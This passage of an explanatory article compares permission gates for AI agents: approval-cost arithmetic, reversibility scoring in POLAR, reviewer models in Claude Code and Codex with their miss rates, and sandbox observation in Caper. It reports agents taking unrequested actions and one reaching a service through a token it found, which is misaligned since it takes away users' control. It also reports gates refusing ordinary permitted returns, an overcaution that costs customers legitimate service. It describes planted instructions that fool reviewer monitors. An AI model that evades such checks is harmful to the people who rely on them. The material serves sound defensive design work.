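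With *q* at 0.136, the value of asking about the deletion with the 99% undo falls from €9.80 to €1.90, and at 0.05 it falls to €0.70. Under the rule, the agent should then delete without asking, even though the deletion is as dangerous as before. A company in this position needs a better approval request, another kind of reviewer or a more reliable undo.

Unnecessary questions make later answers worse, a cost that *c* usually omits. If the catch rate falls by 12 percentage points over 50 requests, each request lowers it by about 0.24 points. If a hundred more deletions like this one come up for approval in the same session, the lower catch rate adds about €3.40 to the cost of asking now. This assumes a steady decline, which nobody has established, but it suggests that fatigue can matter nearly as much as the interruption.

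People's own accounts are consistent with this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 20.6% that they approve by default, and 33.6% that they had become less careful over time. However, about three-quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than others. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the requests.

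*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had switched off approval, and in 31 the request hadn't shown what the command would do. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` is approving whatever that script contains. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests show more clearly whether an action can be undone. The request could name the backup and its expiry date, which would help users more than the word "reversible".

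### POLAR

In October 2026, Kang and colleagues published POLAR, a gate that checks for a way to undo each call that changes something before the call runs. They wrote a table in advance that gives each tool one or more of five undo relations. Each relation has a score, in which *w* is their confidence in the table entry.

| Relation | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the change | Two tools that set and unset one field | *w* |
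| The change can be reversed while some condition holds | Changing the bags on a flight reservation | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool makes up for part of it | Changing flights, at a difference in price | *w* × (1 − *loss*) |
| The call uses up something irreplaceable | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| The call has an effect outside the system | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

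The gate looks up an undo for each proposed call, from last to first, and checks any conditions against the current state. It refuses the calls if it finds no complete undo sequence or if any step scores below 0.80.

The current state affects the score less than this description suggests. Kang and colleagues found only four scores (1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81) among 979 undo sequences that the gate had accepted. All four come from numbers in the table, and the state only determines whether some entries apply. Setting the threshold therefore mainly means deciding which kinds of compensation to accept. Raising it to 0.82 would have excluded 10.7% of those sequences, and 0.86 would have excluded 32.3%.

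POLAR improved the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, it helped the weaker models and hurt the stronger ones. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.291 to 0.473, while Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 0.660 to 0.541. The approval rule may explain this, because a stronger agent makes fewer mistakes, so a refusal is more likely to stop a good call. Kang and colleagues are cautious about the pattern, partly because the score without the gate is used to measure both a model's strength and its gain. In one test, a near-total ban on changes did about as well as the full table, so the undo scores may have contributed little to the airline gains.

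The retail results show the drawback of gating calls on reversibility alone. Suppose a customer asks to return a €20 shirt. *p* is low because the customer requested the return, and *L* is low because a mistake would cost little, so the approval rule would let the call run. POLAR refuses it because the call has an effect outside the system and therefore scores 0. Of the 1,745 refusals that Kang and colleagues examined, 833 were due to effects of this kind, and in another 910 the gate found no complete undo sequence.

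POLAR can also ask the customer to confirm a call instead of refusing it. That might have let the retail returns go through, but Kang and colleagues withheld the results for the version that asks because their surviving records conflict. It is still unknown whether an undo score helps a gate decide when to ask, which is the question most relevant to approval.

### Four ways to judge a call

Gates differ in how much they look at before deciding.

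| Policy | What it looks at | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static label | The tool | Everything that differs between calls |
| Rules on arguments | The tool and its arguments | What a script contains, or whether a backup exists |
| Check of the live state | The tool, its arguments and the current state | What the user wanted, and later events |
| Review by a model | Whatever text the model receives | Facts missing from that text, and attempts to mislead it |

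Current coding agents combine these policies. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code uses a fixed list to let tools that can't change anything run immediately. A rule that checks a call's arguments does the same for file edits inside the project folder, because users can review those in version control. A model reviews all other calls, including shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. This prevents the agent from arguing for its own calls and makes it harder for text planted in a file to reach the reviewing model.

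The August 2026 version also checks the live state in one case. `git reset --hard` discards any uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks, so it is harmless in a clean repository but can destroy a day's work in another. No label on the command could distinguish these situations, so the model now receives the repository's current status before judging such a command.

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. A second model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of those. Only three led to a question for the user. A tool's MCP annotations can also determine whether a call needs approval, according to *Auto-review*,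 OpenAI's documentation for this feature.

Both companies have published error rates for their reviewing models.

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code, 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Codex, invented actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
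| Codex, invented attacks using planted instructions | 0.7% |

Claude Code's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls, and the Codex reviewer refused about 0.9% of the requests users had approved. The 17% miss rate is probably the best guide to how often a reviewer misses an agent's own mistakes, because it comes from real cases. But there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting the shared history.

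Results are much worse on difficult cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous system administration requests. Many were file edits inside the project, which never reached the model because a fixed rule treated all such edits as easy to review and reverse.

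Wu and colleagues compared several kinds of gate on the same tasks. Their own system, Caper, runs each shell command in a sandbox without network access, records what it changes, and gives that record to a model. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. In their example, the user asks an agent to remove build files and recompile. The command `make clean && make` does that in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another. A gate that checks only the command's text must treat both cases the same way.

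They used SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks with hidden dangers, and 102 tasks of their own, each with a harmful program. Each of those 102 also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless program.

| Gate | Harm on SABER | Harm on the 102 tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Rules on the command, with a model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
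| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The 102 tasks favour Caper, because Wu and colleagues designed them so that the command wouldn't reveal the harm. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its reviewer, so the results don't measure Anthropic's own version. Another test better isolates the benefit of observation. When Caper's reviewer had to predict a command's effects from the files, only 3.9% of the tasks ended in harm, but the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it observed the effects instead, slightly more tasks ended in harm, but it blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins, since it no longer had to refuse commands just because it was unsure.

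Observation added little delay or cost, with a median approval time of 3.2 seconds and a total cost of about two cents per task. But it works only when software can run the call and then discard the result. It can't test how a recipient will react to an email, because that would require sending it. The gate can check the recipient, the attachment and where the attachment came from, but a person or another system must then judge whether to allow the call. Hossain and colleagues' monitor makes this judgment for data by tracking which files the agent used to make other files. It caught 89.2% of 120 forbidden steps. When its records are incomplete, it reports "unknown", and a cautious gate can refuse the call.

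For a shell tool, a static label is the least useful of the four policies, because it must either stop both versions of `make clean` or allow both. Static labels work better for tools with one narrow effect. Making the labels more detailed won't necessarily help, since Waghmare and Sufi's finer recovery classes did not reduce the number of approval requests when they replayed recorded runs.

### A minimum that models can't lower

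A good argument for keeping static labels is that any run-time check can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to influence it. A company could therefore use static labels to set a minimum level of caution for each tool, which run-time checks could raise but never lower. If a planted message led the reviewing model to classify the files in the contracts folder as duplicates, the gate would still stop the deletion.

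The threat is real, but its size is uncertain. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers inside OpenAI misled the Codex reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such a system ever to provide firm guarantees. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no gate, so most of that resistance came from the agents rather than the reviewer. The attacks were also tuned to an older Claude model.

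The approval rule can test whether a fixed minimum is worthwhile. Suppose a model reviews every call and misses a share *m* of the mistakes. A person who must also approve the call can catch only what the model has missed, so the extra question is worthwhile when

*pmqH* > *c*

With *m* at 0.17 and the earlier values for the rest, *H* has to exceed about €2,100. An ordinary deletion costs €698 on average, well below that threshold, while a permanent deletion of the same data costs €50,000. Attacks strengthen the case, because *m* is close to 1 when an attacker has fooled the model. For ordinary deletions, though, the extra question would be worth asking only if such attacks caused at least about one deletion in 150. The argument therefore supports a fixed minimum for a few very damaging calls, but not for everything that a worst-case label would cover.

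Whether the minimum blocks a call or asks for approval also matters. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of an agent's work. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent later tried things that nobody had requested, such as reading private messages. The "never" rules blocked all 31 attempts they covered, but people approved 133 of the 199 attempts covered by "ask" rules.

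This group blocked fewer unrequested actions overall than people who had to approve every action. Setting rules in advance may have made them less watchful, but the comparison can't establish this because each person's rules determined which requests they saw. The study shows that the protection from a minimum of "ask" depends on how well the person answering judges each request. For a call that should almost never happen, "never" is safer, and a user who needs the action can perform it without the agent.

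A fixed minimum is most reliable when ordinary code enforces it. Claude Code applies a user's permission rules before the model sees a call, so a rule that forbids a command applies however the model would classify it. Claude Code also has "hard denies", which are actions the model must never approve, such as sending secrets to outsiders. These are less reliable because the model has to correctly identify that a command would send secrets. Neither kind of rule helps if the agent reaches the same service by a route the gate doesn't control, as the PocketOS agent did with the token it found. In that case, the service itself has to enforce the limit.

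Labels can also be wrong. Yan tested a model that sorts tools into categories from their descriptions. With a "never" rule for each category, the gate would have failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and would have stopped 4% that it should have allowed. A run-time check can add caution when a tool's minimum level is too mild, but it can't correct a minimum that is too strict, because the design doesn't let it lower the level. POLAR's refusals of ordinary returns show how much useful work a strict table can prevent.

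The check also has to run on a call before it can add caution. Claude Code lets edits inside the project run without review, so its model can't raise the level for a dangerous one. Broad permissions create the same problem. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules allow any Python program. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores rules that broad so that the model can review the commands. This is consistent with a fixed minimum, since it stops a label from switching off the later checks.

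*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a layered gate that could include such a minimum. It applies fixed prohibitions first, then fixed permissions, and sends everything else to a person. It also sorts actions by how much damage they can do and whether anyone can undo them. For the office agent, the prohibitions might cover emptying the trash and emailing payroll files to outsiders. A refund above €1,000 might always need a person's approval. The agent could send lunch invitations freely, and it could delete a file without asking if a check found a working backup.
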